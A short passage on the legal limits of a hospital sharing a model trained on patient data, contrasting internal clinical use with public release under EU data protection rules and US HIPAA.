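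Even if the evidence still falls short, the hospital's own doctors might be able to use the model to treat patients, but a public download would be very hard to justify under EU or US law. In the EU, the hospital has to treat the model as personal data, so it needs a legal basis for using it and must meet the stricter conditions that apply to health information. In the US, if the model reveals identifiable health information, the hospital needs the patients' authorisation or another ground that HIPAA permits before sharing the model.
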